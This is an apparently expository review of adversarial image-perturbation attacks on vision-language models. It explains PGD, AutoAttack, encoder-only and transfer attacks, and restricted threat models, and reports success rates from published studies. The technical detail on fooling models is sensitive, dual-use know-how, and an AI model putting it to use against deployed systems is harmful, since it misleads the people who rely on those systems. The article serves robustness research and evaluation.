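# Constrained and structured adversarial attacks as probes of multimodal model robustness

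## Multimodal models and how adversarial attacks on them work

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, such as images, text, audio or video. Most research on how these models fail concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text or answer in text about images. An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input, called a perturbation, that makes the model err. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) made such a change to a photograph of a military tank, and the VLM they tested described an ambulance. In a restricted attack, the researcher limits the allowed changes, for instance to a few pixels, a patch or a written word, which makes an error harder to find but easier to trace to a cause. The search works in much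 the same way with or without these limits, and it depends on how a VLM turns an image into numbers.

### From an image to an answer

Many VLMs build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained its two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The vision encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. For each batch of N pairs, training compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

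A model trained this way can classify pictures without seeing labelled examples of the categories. The user writes each category into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with the image at (0.6, 0.8), the dog sentence at (0.8, 0.6) and the cat sentence at (1, 0). The image's similarity would be 0.96 to the dog sentence and 0.60 to the cat sentence, so CLIP would pick "dog". CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and then converts them into probabilities. At the cap, a lead of 0.02 in similarity makes one label about seven times as probable as the other. An attack that turns the image vector by a small angle can therefore reverse a confident answer when two labels have nearly equal similarities to the image.

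CLIP ranks texts but cannot write any. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected its vision encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model, and named the result LLaVA. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares and produces one vector for each. A matrix W converts these into vectors of the length that the language model uses for words:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here Z_v are the vectors from the encoder and H_v are the converted ones. The language model receives H_v and the vectors for the user's question as its prompt, and generates its answer word by word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of the field, presents this combination of an encoder, a small projector and a language model as a minimal template. LLaVA-1.5, the version that many attack studies use, replaces the single matrix with a two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*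 (2024) describes.

Liu and colleagues first trained LLaVA's W alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained W and the language model together on instructions and answers. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout, which matters a good deal for attacks because its weights are identical to those of an encoder that anyone can download.

### The usual test tasks

Researchers mostly measure an attack's damage on three tasks. One is zero-shot classification, the procedure with category sentences described above, scored by the share of images the model labels correctly. The best CLIP model in the 2021 paper reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples.

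In captioning, the model describes an image in a sentence. The usual score, CIDEr, rewards word sequences that also occur in captions people wrote for the same image, and gives more credit for distinctive ones. It can exceed 100 because it is not a percentage. In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about the image, and the score reflects agreement with human answers. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without any attack, the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has a CIDEr score of 115.5 on the COCO captioning set and an accuracy of 74.5% on the question set VQAv2.

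### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for an image, y for the right answer and f for the model. An adversarial example, in the definition that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use, is an altered image x′ within a set distance of x for which the model errs although it was right about x itself. To find one, an attacker needs a quantity to push on. This is the loss L, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole task into one line:

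$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, θ is the model's weights, and S is the feasible set, which contains every perturbation the attacker may use. For a VLM, y is a text, and the loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to it.

A feasible set usually consists of all perturbations up to some size, and a norm is the rule for measuring size. Three norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ0 norm (not a norm in the strict mathematical sense) counts how many values change at all. Take an image of three grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255:

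| Perturbation δ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, −3) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 5.2 | 3 |
| (0, 60, 0) | 60 | 60 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 4 allows the first two perturbations but not the last, which a viewer would see at once as a bright dot, while an ℓ0 limit of 1 allows only the last. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of fault an attack can find, and an attack often has to be rebuilt for each norm. *AuxBlocks* (2019) notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack comes in three versions, one per norm. The limit is the budget, ε, which papers usually write as a fraction of the brightness range. Under ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 lets every colour value in the picture change by up to four steps out of 255.

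An attack can also be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong output, or targeted, succeeding only with a particular one. Targeted attacks on VLMs succeed far less often. Zini and colleagues attacked four open models (Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision) on 1,000 ImageNet images and used a separate language model to judge whether the descriptions had changed. At ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255), the untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model. When the description had to match another image drawn at random, success ranged from 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. However, this ε allows large perturbations, and the study did not test random noise of the same size, which may have been enough to cause some of the untargeted successes.

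Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the loss. With black-box access, the attacker has weaker options. One is to send many queries and work from the model's scores, or only from its final answers. The other is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and then tries it on the target model. VLMs also allow an intermediate case, which Mei and colleagues call gray-box, where the attacker has only the vision encoder.

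### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues established as a benchmark for robustness in 2017. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the usual test for defences. PGD starts from the original image, or better from a random point in the feasible set around it, and repeats three operations:

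1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel brightens.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
3. Project the result back into the feasible set. Under an ℓ∞ budget this means trimming any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value.

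In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Suppose that the original pixels are (100, 150, 200), the budget is 4 and the step is 2. After a few rounds the search has arrived at (103, 149, 197), where the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, −0.02). The signs are (+, −, −), so the step leads to (105, 147, 195). The first pixel may not exceed 104 and the third may not fall below 196. Projection therefore gives (104, 147, 196), and the next round begins there. (Real implementations also keep each value between 0 and 255.)

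An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the third pixel doesn't reduce how much the first can change. The attack therefore moves every pixel and uses only the sign of the gradient, even though the first pixel matters forty times as much as the third. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ0 budget, the pixels share a single limit, so both the step and the projection have to change. A targeted attack uses the same loop, but sets y to the desired text and decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

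PGD is strong because it repeats its step. The fast gradient sign method, which came before it, takes a single step of size ε. In tests by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255, the single step fooled a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. But when they passed the same perturbed images to a vision transformer, a network of a different design, the single step succeeded on 11.9% and the ten steps on only 7.5%, because the extra steps had fitted the perturbations to the particular features of the surrogate, ResNet-50. Methods designed for transfer do better, and one reached 46.3% on the same transformer.

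To test how close PGD comes to finding the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small images, and they acknowledged that there could be isolated, worse perturbations that gradient-based methods don't find. A failed PGD attack is therefore some evidence of robustness, but not proof.

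### Why one perturbation spoils several tasks

An attacker with the full LLaVA model could run PGD separately for captioning and for each question set. Mei and colleagues did something cheaper. Their attack uses the vision encoder alone and looks for the perturbation that turns the image's patch vectors as far as possible from where they were, again by cosine similarity. It involves no question, no caption and no language model. They compared it with a white-box attack (APGD, a variant of PGD) that they computed for one task and then tried on the others, all on LLaVA-1.5:

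| Attack computed for | COCO captioning (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captioning | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Vision encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both question sets, the attack made for the task does the most damage, but the encoder attack always does more than any attack borrowed from another task. The encoder attack is effective across tasks because the language model gets all its information about the picture from the vectors the encoder produces, whatever the question. If those vectors are wrong, every answer that depends on them is at risk.

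Mei and colleagues support this with a short proof. If a single matrix W connects the encoder to the language model, a shift of size Δ in the encoder's output becomes a shift of at least σ·Δ in the language model's input, where σ is the smallest factor by which W can scale a vector's length. They measured σ at about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5, so at least about 60% of the shift would reach the language model. However, LLaVA-1.5 connects the two with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, so the bound does not strictly apply. A shifted input also does not guarantee a wrong answer, so the measurements in the table are stronger evidence than the proof.

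Captioning lost 94% of its score, while VQAv2 lost about half. Mei and colleagues point out that the language model gives more weight to the text prompt in VQA than in captioning (0.47 on average, against 0.35) and slightly less to the image. The difference is probably also due in part to VQAv2's many yes-or-no questions, which a model can often guess correctly.

The effect of an attack also depends on which vectors it disturbs. CLIP's encoder produces patch vectors and one summary vector for the whole image, which CLIP itself uses for classification. When Mei and colleagues attacked only the summary vector, LLaVA's captioning score fell no lower than 25.5, because LLaVA uses the patch vectors.

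### Why models that share an encoder share its weaknesses

The same reasoning extends from tasks to models. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, list LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 among the VLMs built around CLIP-type encoders. Newer model families also often use one encoder for several model sizes. Zini and colleagues note that the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen's VLM share an encoder. The encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of the four models they attacked, so attacking it also takes little compute. For Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes and failed.

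The weakness carries over to other models when their encoders have the same weights. At ε = 4/255, the encoder attack by Mei and colleagues lowered the COCO score of the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 119.2 to 6.5, and that of OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, from 79.7 to 3.7. The attack had much less effect when the weights differed. Perturbations computed on OpenAI's CLIP encoder lowered the score of Qwen-VL, an older Qwen model with a larger, separately trained CLIP-type encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2, even at ε = 16/255. At ε = 8/255, they had almost no effect on LLaVA with FARE, a version of CLIP's encoder retrained on attacked images.

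Perturbations computed on FARE transferred much better, cutting MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that FARE filters out faint, model-specific noise, so an attack on it has to find changes that also disturb other encoders.

Huang and colleagues used a pool of up to 64 CLIP-type encoders to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any image, and tested it on encoders and VLMs outside that pool. At ε = 12/255, it reduced zero-shot accuracy by an average of 75.6% across nine encoders and eight datasets. They call this figure an attack success rate, but it is a relative drop in score, not a share of images. On COCO captioning, the score fell by 64.1% for BLIP-2 and 29.6% for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4's score fell by 4.0% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

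## How restricted attacks differ from full-strength attacks

The attacks described so far may change every pixel of an image by up to ε, so they search a very large feasible set. A full-strength attack is the strongest known search over an entire standard set of this kind, while a restricted attack searches a set that the researcher has narrowed. A result from one is often weaker evidence about the other than it seems.

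### Four ways to narrow the feasible set

A researcher can limit the support, which is the set of pixels that an attack may change. A mask M has a one for each of these pixels and a zero for every other, and multiplying it with the perturbation pixel by pixel (written ⊙) erases all changes outside the support:

$$x' = x + M \odot \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only the pixels inside a thin X-shaped mask, which covers about 1.76% of the image, or roughly 880 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. The search works much like projected gradient descent, except that the projection also returns every pixel outside the X to its original value.

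The researcher can also lower the perturbation budget ε, for instance from 8/255 to 1/255. The attack searches in the same way but clips the perturbation to a smaller range.

A parametric transformation removes the free choice of pixel values altogether. The attacker may only apply a fixed operation T, such as brightening or rotating the image, and choose its settings θ:

$$x' = T_\theta(x)$$

If the transformation T multiplies all pixel values by one number and adds another, the attacker chooses two numbers, compared with 150,528 in an ordinary attack on a 224 × 224 colour image.

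In a semantic edit, the attacker changes something a viewer would recognise, such as the colour of a car or a word on a sign. No simple formula defines the set of such edits. Someone also has to check what the correct answer is after the edit, because painting a red car blue, for example, changes the answer to "What colour is the car?".

| Restriction | Inputs the attacker may use | Inside the full ℓ∞ set of budget ε? |
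|---|---|---|
| Support | x + M ⊙ δ, with no value changing by more than ε | Yes |
| Budget | x + δ, with no value changing by more than a smaller ε′ | Yes |
| Transformation | T_θ(x) for a stated range of θ | Only if no value changes by more than ε |
| Content | Images with a stated change to an object or word | Almost never |

### What a success or a failure proves

If every perturbation in a small set also belongs to a larger one, a model that errs on a perturbation from the small set is vulnerable in both. A failed search of the small set proves nothing about the larger one, which holds many perturbations that the search never tried. It also proves little about the small set unless the search was thorough. Only a mathematical proof can fully establish that the model is robust. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in a stated set alters the output, and this proof also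 covers every smaller set inside that one.

A model with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose that it answers correctly as long as the score 4x₁ + x₂ stays above some threshold, and that the present input clears the threshold by 0.3. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The score can then fall by 0.1 times the sum of the weights within the attacker's reach:

| Coordinates the attacker may change | Largest fall in the score | Result | Budget needed to succeed |
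|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5 | Succeeds | Just over 0.06 |
| x₁ only | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | Succeeds | Just over 0.075 |
| x₂ only | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Fails | Just over 0.3 |

The successful attack on x₁ alone proves that the model is also vulnerable when both coordinates may change. The model withstands every permitted change to x₂ alone, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that it is robust at ε = 0.1. An attacker also needs a larger budget when fewer coordinates may change.

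In this example, anyone can work out the best attack from the weights, but no one can do that for a VLM. An attacker who doesn't know the weights might try one random change to x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1. The score falls far enough only if the change is below −0.075, which happens one time in eight. The attack fails the other seven times, even though the set contains attacks that work.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, so the measured robustness is only an upper bound on the true robustness. They also note that an attacker with more freedom can always imitate one with less. If a model appears more robust against the freer attacker, on the same images and with the same goal, the evaluation must have been incomplete. They call this pattern "hardness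 inversion".

When Zini and colleagues raised the budget of their targeted attacks from 0.05 to 0.20, the success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. The drop is no larger than the variation between runs, but quadrupling the budget would normally raise the success rate. They interpret the low rate as high robustness, but it may instead reflect their search, which ran for only 50 steps.

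### Restricted sets that lie outside the standard one

In a patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in a small region to any values, so a pixel can go from black to white, a change of 255/255. An ℓ∞ attack would need a budget of 255/255 to include every such change, and that budget allows any image. A patch attack is therefore not a narrower version of an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, even though it changes far fewer pixels.

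The patch set isn't smaller in ℓ2 (straight-line) length either. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. Turning a black 7 × 7 pixel square white gives about 12.1, and most patches cover more pixels than that.

In the two-input model, an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.25, and fails. An attacker who can change only x₂, but by up to 0.5, can lower the score by 0.5, and succeeds. So a successful patch attack does not show that faint noise over the whole image would also work, and a defence against faint noise may not stop a patch.

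Transformations raise the same difficulty. Gilmer and colleagues mention shifting an image by one pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice but is a large change under any of the usual norms. If the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, every pixel flips between black and white.

Hu and colleagues write that XSPA has "a much stricter attack budget" than full-image noise and movable patches. This is true of full-image noise with the same ε, because limiting changes to the X only removes options, but not of full-image noise with a smaller ε. Patches are restricted differently, since they allow much larger changes to each pixel but only within a small region, while the X runs across the picture.

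### AutoAttack

A failed attack is only as informative as the search behind it, and by 2020 stronger attacks had broken many published defences. In response, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with the usual loss.** APGD is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and it continues from the best point so far.
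- **APGD with another loss,** aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- **FAB,** which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- **Square Attack,** which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, sends the results to the model and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks often succeed on different images. On one model, accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the individual attacks and 18.5% under all four combined.

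The second loss is there because the usual one, cross-entropy, can stop giving directions. Suppose that a model gives the right class a score of 10 and the next two classes 7 and 4. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decision, but the probability of the right class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another:

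$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the right class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The targeted runs use a variant with a chosen wrong class in the numerator. One tested model had this fault. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while all four attacks together lowered it to 40.2%.

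Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 image classifiers from recent papers on defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one classifier, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. In the most extreme case, cross-entropy APGD left a model at 89.5% accuracy and APGD with the new loss left it at 0%, although both searched the same feasible set with the same budget. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its settings are fixed, so unlike an adaptive attack, it does not use knowledge of a particular defence.

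### Full-strength attacks on vision-language models

AutoAttack needs scores for a fixed list of classes, which a VLM that writes free text does not have. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, therefore used only APGD, to lower the probability of a correct caption or answer. They attacked OpenFlamingo, a nine-billion-parameter VLM, with 500 steps on 1,000 examples from each dataset. The model's COCO captioning score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at ε = 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human-written captions randomly assigned from other images scored about 3. At the same two values of ε, accuracy on the question set OK-VQA fell from 34.7% to 1.9% and 1.1%.

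They also measured how much the length of the search matters, using 100 COCO images and a budget of 1/255:

| APGD steps | Captioning score after an untargeted attack | Targeted attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12 |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83 |

Every row used the same model and the same set of allowed perturbations. A researcher who stopped the attack after ten steps would have concluded that no attack could make OpenFlamingo produce a chosen caption at this perturbation budget.

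Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the pixel changes in each untargeted perturbation and set the rest to zero. The captioning score was still only 25.0 at 1/255 and 3.7 at 4/255. They did not re-optimize the changes to the remaining pixels, so an attack designed for those pixels from the start would do at least as much damage.

OpenFlamingo is now an old model, but the dependence on search strength persists in later work. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA with several vision encoders and attacked each version in two ways at ε = 8/255. One was a single APGD run of 100 steps against one correct caption or answer. The other, which they call APGD-Ensemble, used several correct captions or answers as targets to push away from, and then attacked the images that had held out once more with more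 precise arithmetic. They used 500 images per dataset and averaged the question-answering results over four datasets:

| Vision encoder | COCO captioning: no attack / single / ensemble | Question answering (%): no attack / single / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 / 6.3 / 1.6 | 54.6 / 12.5 / 0 |
| FARE | 108.7 / 48.6 / 17.9 | 48.5 / 25.9 / 14.2 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 / 70.9 / 43.9 | 44.6 / 25.8 / 21.3 |
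| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 / 81.0 / 53.1 | 51.9 / 32.5 / 25.9 |

Like FARE, the two AdvXL encoders were trained on attacked images, but with image-text pairs and on a much larger scale. In question answering, the single run shows no real difference between FARE and AdvXL-H, while the stronger search puts AdvXL-H seven points ahead. A weak search can therefore mislead even about which of two models is more robust.

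Malik and colleagues also retested a low-compute defence that adds text to the prompt, such as a warning that someone may have altered the image. Earlier work had found that it helped against a single APGD run, but against APGD-Ensemble it made only a marginal difference to LLaVA with the ordinary encoder.

Attacks on the vision encoder alone search the same set of allowed perturbations as attacks on the whole model, but they optimize a different loss. Each kind did more damage than the other on some of LLaVA's tasks, so a full-strength evaluation of a VLM should probably run both and count the model's worse result on each image.

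*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) shows how often a shift in the encoder's output carries through to the answer, using targeted attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 200 COCO images and ε = 16/255. The search ran for 500 steps against the encoder, then for 500 more through the whole model with the target caption. On 38 images, the encoder stage came close to its target and the model's answer contained the target word. On nine others, the encoder stage came equally close but the word never appeared. The paper labels the remaining 153 images "resistant" because the encoder stage did not come close enough. Some of them may have needed only a longer search, since targeted success in the table above rose from 56% at 500 steps to 83% at 5,000.

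Failed transfer is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the search never used the target model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) examines why perturbations computed on one encoder often fail on other VLMs, and attributes the failures to where the changes fall. Many land on the background, and too few cover the parts of the image that the answer depends on. Such a failure is a fault in the attack and does not show that the target model is robust.

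### Worst-case assurance and diagnosis

Although one successful restricted attack is enough to disprove the claim that no attacker within a stated threat model can make the model err, no number of failed ones can support it, because they cover only some of the attacks the threat model allows. Assurance that the claim is true requires the strongest available search over all the allowed attacks, or a proof.

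Gilmer and colleagues question whether the standard set is the right one to defend. They sort attackers by what each is allowed to do. The most limited can only make unnoticeable changes. Others can visibly alter an image as long as they keep its content, supply any input that looks unsuspicious, or supply any input that contains some required content. The least limited can supply anything. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case, as of 2018, in which an attacker needed the change to be unnoticeable. For example, they note that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

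Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to the standard set of changes extends to changes outside it. They used Mądry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A model from the same work later kept 88.5% accuracy against Croce and Hein's four attacks within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit but changed only background pixels at least a few pixels away from the digit, so that a person could still read it. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, taking a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the model.

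The standard set does have an advantage for basic research. If ε is small enough, the altered image has the same correct label as the original, so nobody has to label the new images. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, notes in it that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research when it reveals shortcomings of neural networks, even without a realistic attacker.

XSPA confines its changes to a faint X, which few attackers would have a reason to do. Hu and colleagues present it as a way to find out how little geometric freedom is enough to disrupt a VLM. Researchers cannot learn this from a full-strength attack. Such an attack leaves LLaVA with the ordinary encoder at a captioning score of 1.6, and when nearly every image fails, researchers can no longer tell from the failures which parts of an image or which tasks are most fragile.

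In the two-input model, the attack on both coordinates shows only that the model can fail. Comparing separate attacks on x₁ and x₂ with the same budget shows that the model depends mostly on x₁. For a real model, this comparison is valid only if both searches were equally thorough, since otherwise the difference in results may come from the search.

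## How many input dimensions an attack needs

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each of which is one dimension of the model's input. An attack limited to a few pixels, a line or a patch changes only some of these values. For a linear model, a short calculation shows how much this weakens the attack. Experiments on image classifiers closely match the calculation, as long as researchers pick the dimensions at random.

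### The linear case

Take a model whose score for the right answer is a weighted sum of its d input values:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The model errs once the score falls below zero. Suppose that the attacker may change k of the values by up to ε each, which is an ℓ∞ budget. The best attack moves each of the k values by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Value i then contributes ε·|w_i|, and the total fall is

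$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{d} \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

where S is the support. The approximation holds if S is a random sample, because its weights are then about as large on average as all the others. With one tenth of the values, the attack has about one tenth of its full effect, and the attacker needs ten times the budget to make up for the loss.

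Under an ℓ2 budget, the values share a single limit. The best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2} \;\approx\; \varepsilon \cdot \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \cdot \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2}$$

One tenth of the values now gives about 32% of the full effect. To see where the difference comes from, take a model with 10,000 inputs that all have a weight of 1, and two budgets that are equally strong when every value is free:

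| Values the attacker may change | ℓ∞ budget of 0.1: change per value | Fall in score | ℓ2 budget of 10: change per value | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.32 | 316 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

An attacker who loses access to most of the input values can change the remaining ones more under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the perturbation as a whole, but not under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each value separately.

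Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derive the general rule. If an attack can change only k of the d input dimensions, with a perturbation of size at most ε in the ℓp norm, its effect scales as ε·(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The scaling factor is therefore k/d for ℓ∞ and √(k/d) for ℓ2. The rule fails for the ℓ1 norm, because the best attack then puts the whole perturbation on the one value with the largest weight. Its effect depends on whether the sampled dimensions include a large weight, so averages predict it poorly.

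### Measurements on image classifiers

Neural networks are not linear, so whether the rule applies to them is a matter for experiment. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied it under the ℓ2 norm. They restricted perturbations to a random subspace. A subspace of dimension m contains every perturbation that one can build by adding up multiples of m fixed patterns. A pattern may be a single pixel value, but it may also spread over the whole image. Fawzi and colleagues drew the patterns at random and then looked for the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changed the model's answer. If r* is the smallest such perturbation with no restriction and r_S the smallest in the subspace, their result is

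$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \cdot \|r^*\|_2$$

This is the ℓ2 rule from the linear case, written as the budget the attacker needs. When m = 1, the attacker can only move along one random direction, which amounts to adding random noise. For an image with 150,528 values, that noise must be about 388 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. The factor drops to 10 when the attacker can use 1% of the dimensions, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that a perturbation ten times the minimum may still be too faint to see.

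For linear classifiers, they proved the formula with bounds that are within about 15% of it when the subspace has at least 250 dimensions. They then tested it on four trained networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the input dimensions. The average perturbation length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, it was 1.04 times the prediction at a hundredth of the dimensions. Individual images varied more, especially on small inputs. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the standard deviation was 0.34 at a hundredth of the dimensions, but that is only about eight of each image's 784 dimensions.

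Fawzi and colleagues also tried a subspace that was not fully random, built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 input values. A combination of these words, too faint to see in the printed picture, made the network label an image "pineapple". This is a single demonstration, but it suggests the formula can hold approximately for patterns with a recognisable shape.

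Godfrey and colleagues measured the success of PGD instead of the smallest perturbation, and covered ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2. Their largest experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier and 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they drew a new random set of values that the attack could change and ran 16 steps of PGD, repeating this for eight set sizes and eight budgets. They plotted success against budget, with one curve per set size.

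The curves had the same shape and differed only in their horizontal scale. When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied each ℓ∞ budget by k/d, the curves almost coincided. Under ℓ2 the same happened with √(k/d). The success of an ℓ∞ attack therefore depended on a single number:

$$\text{success}(k, \varepsilon) = F\!\left(\varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

The function F differs between models, and they did not try to find a formula for it. They found the same pattern with smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fit was worse under ℓ1, as the derivation suggests, although they suspected their search also worked poorly in that case.

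They report that success fell markedly only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the values. This is consistent with a rule under which the effect shrinks in proportion to k, because the rule concerns the fall in the score, while the success rate levels off once the budget is far larger than most images require. If a tenth of the budget would still be enough, limiting the attack to a tenth of the values makes little difference to the success rate. The 10% mark is therefore specific to the budgets tested and to models without a defence. With a more robust model, success would probably start to fall at a larger share.

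Godfrey and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model got the image wrong afterward, even if it had already got that image wrong without the attack. Their ResNet-50 was right on 72.84% of the validation images, so the success curves start at roughly 27% with no attack. They also found that some common step sizes for PGD were too small for the perturbation ever to reach its limit. They instead used a step size that accounts for the number of free dimensions, since otherwise a weak search could have looked like an effect of dimension.

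Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for an old explanation of adversarial examples, that networks behave almost linearly around each image. A change of 1/255 in one input value does very little, but the effects of 150,528 such changes add up when they all push the score the same way. The fit doesn't prove this explanation, since they note that other theories predict the same scaling.

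### Which dimensions the attacker controls

These results are averages over random subspaces, and attacks restricted to different subspaces of the same size can differ greatly in how well they work. The two-input model in the previous section had the score 4x₁ + x₂. An attack on x₁ alone succeeded and an attack on x₂ alone failed, although each controlled half of the dimensions.

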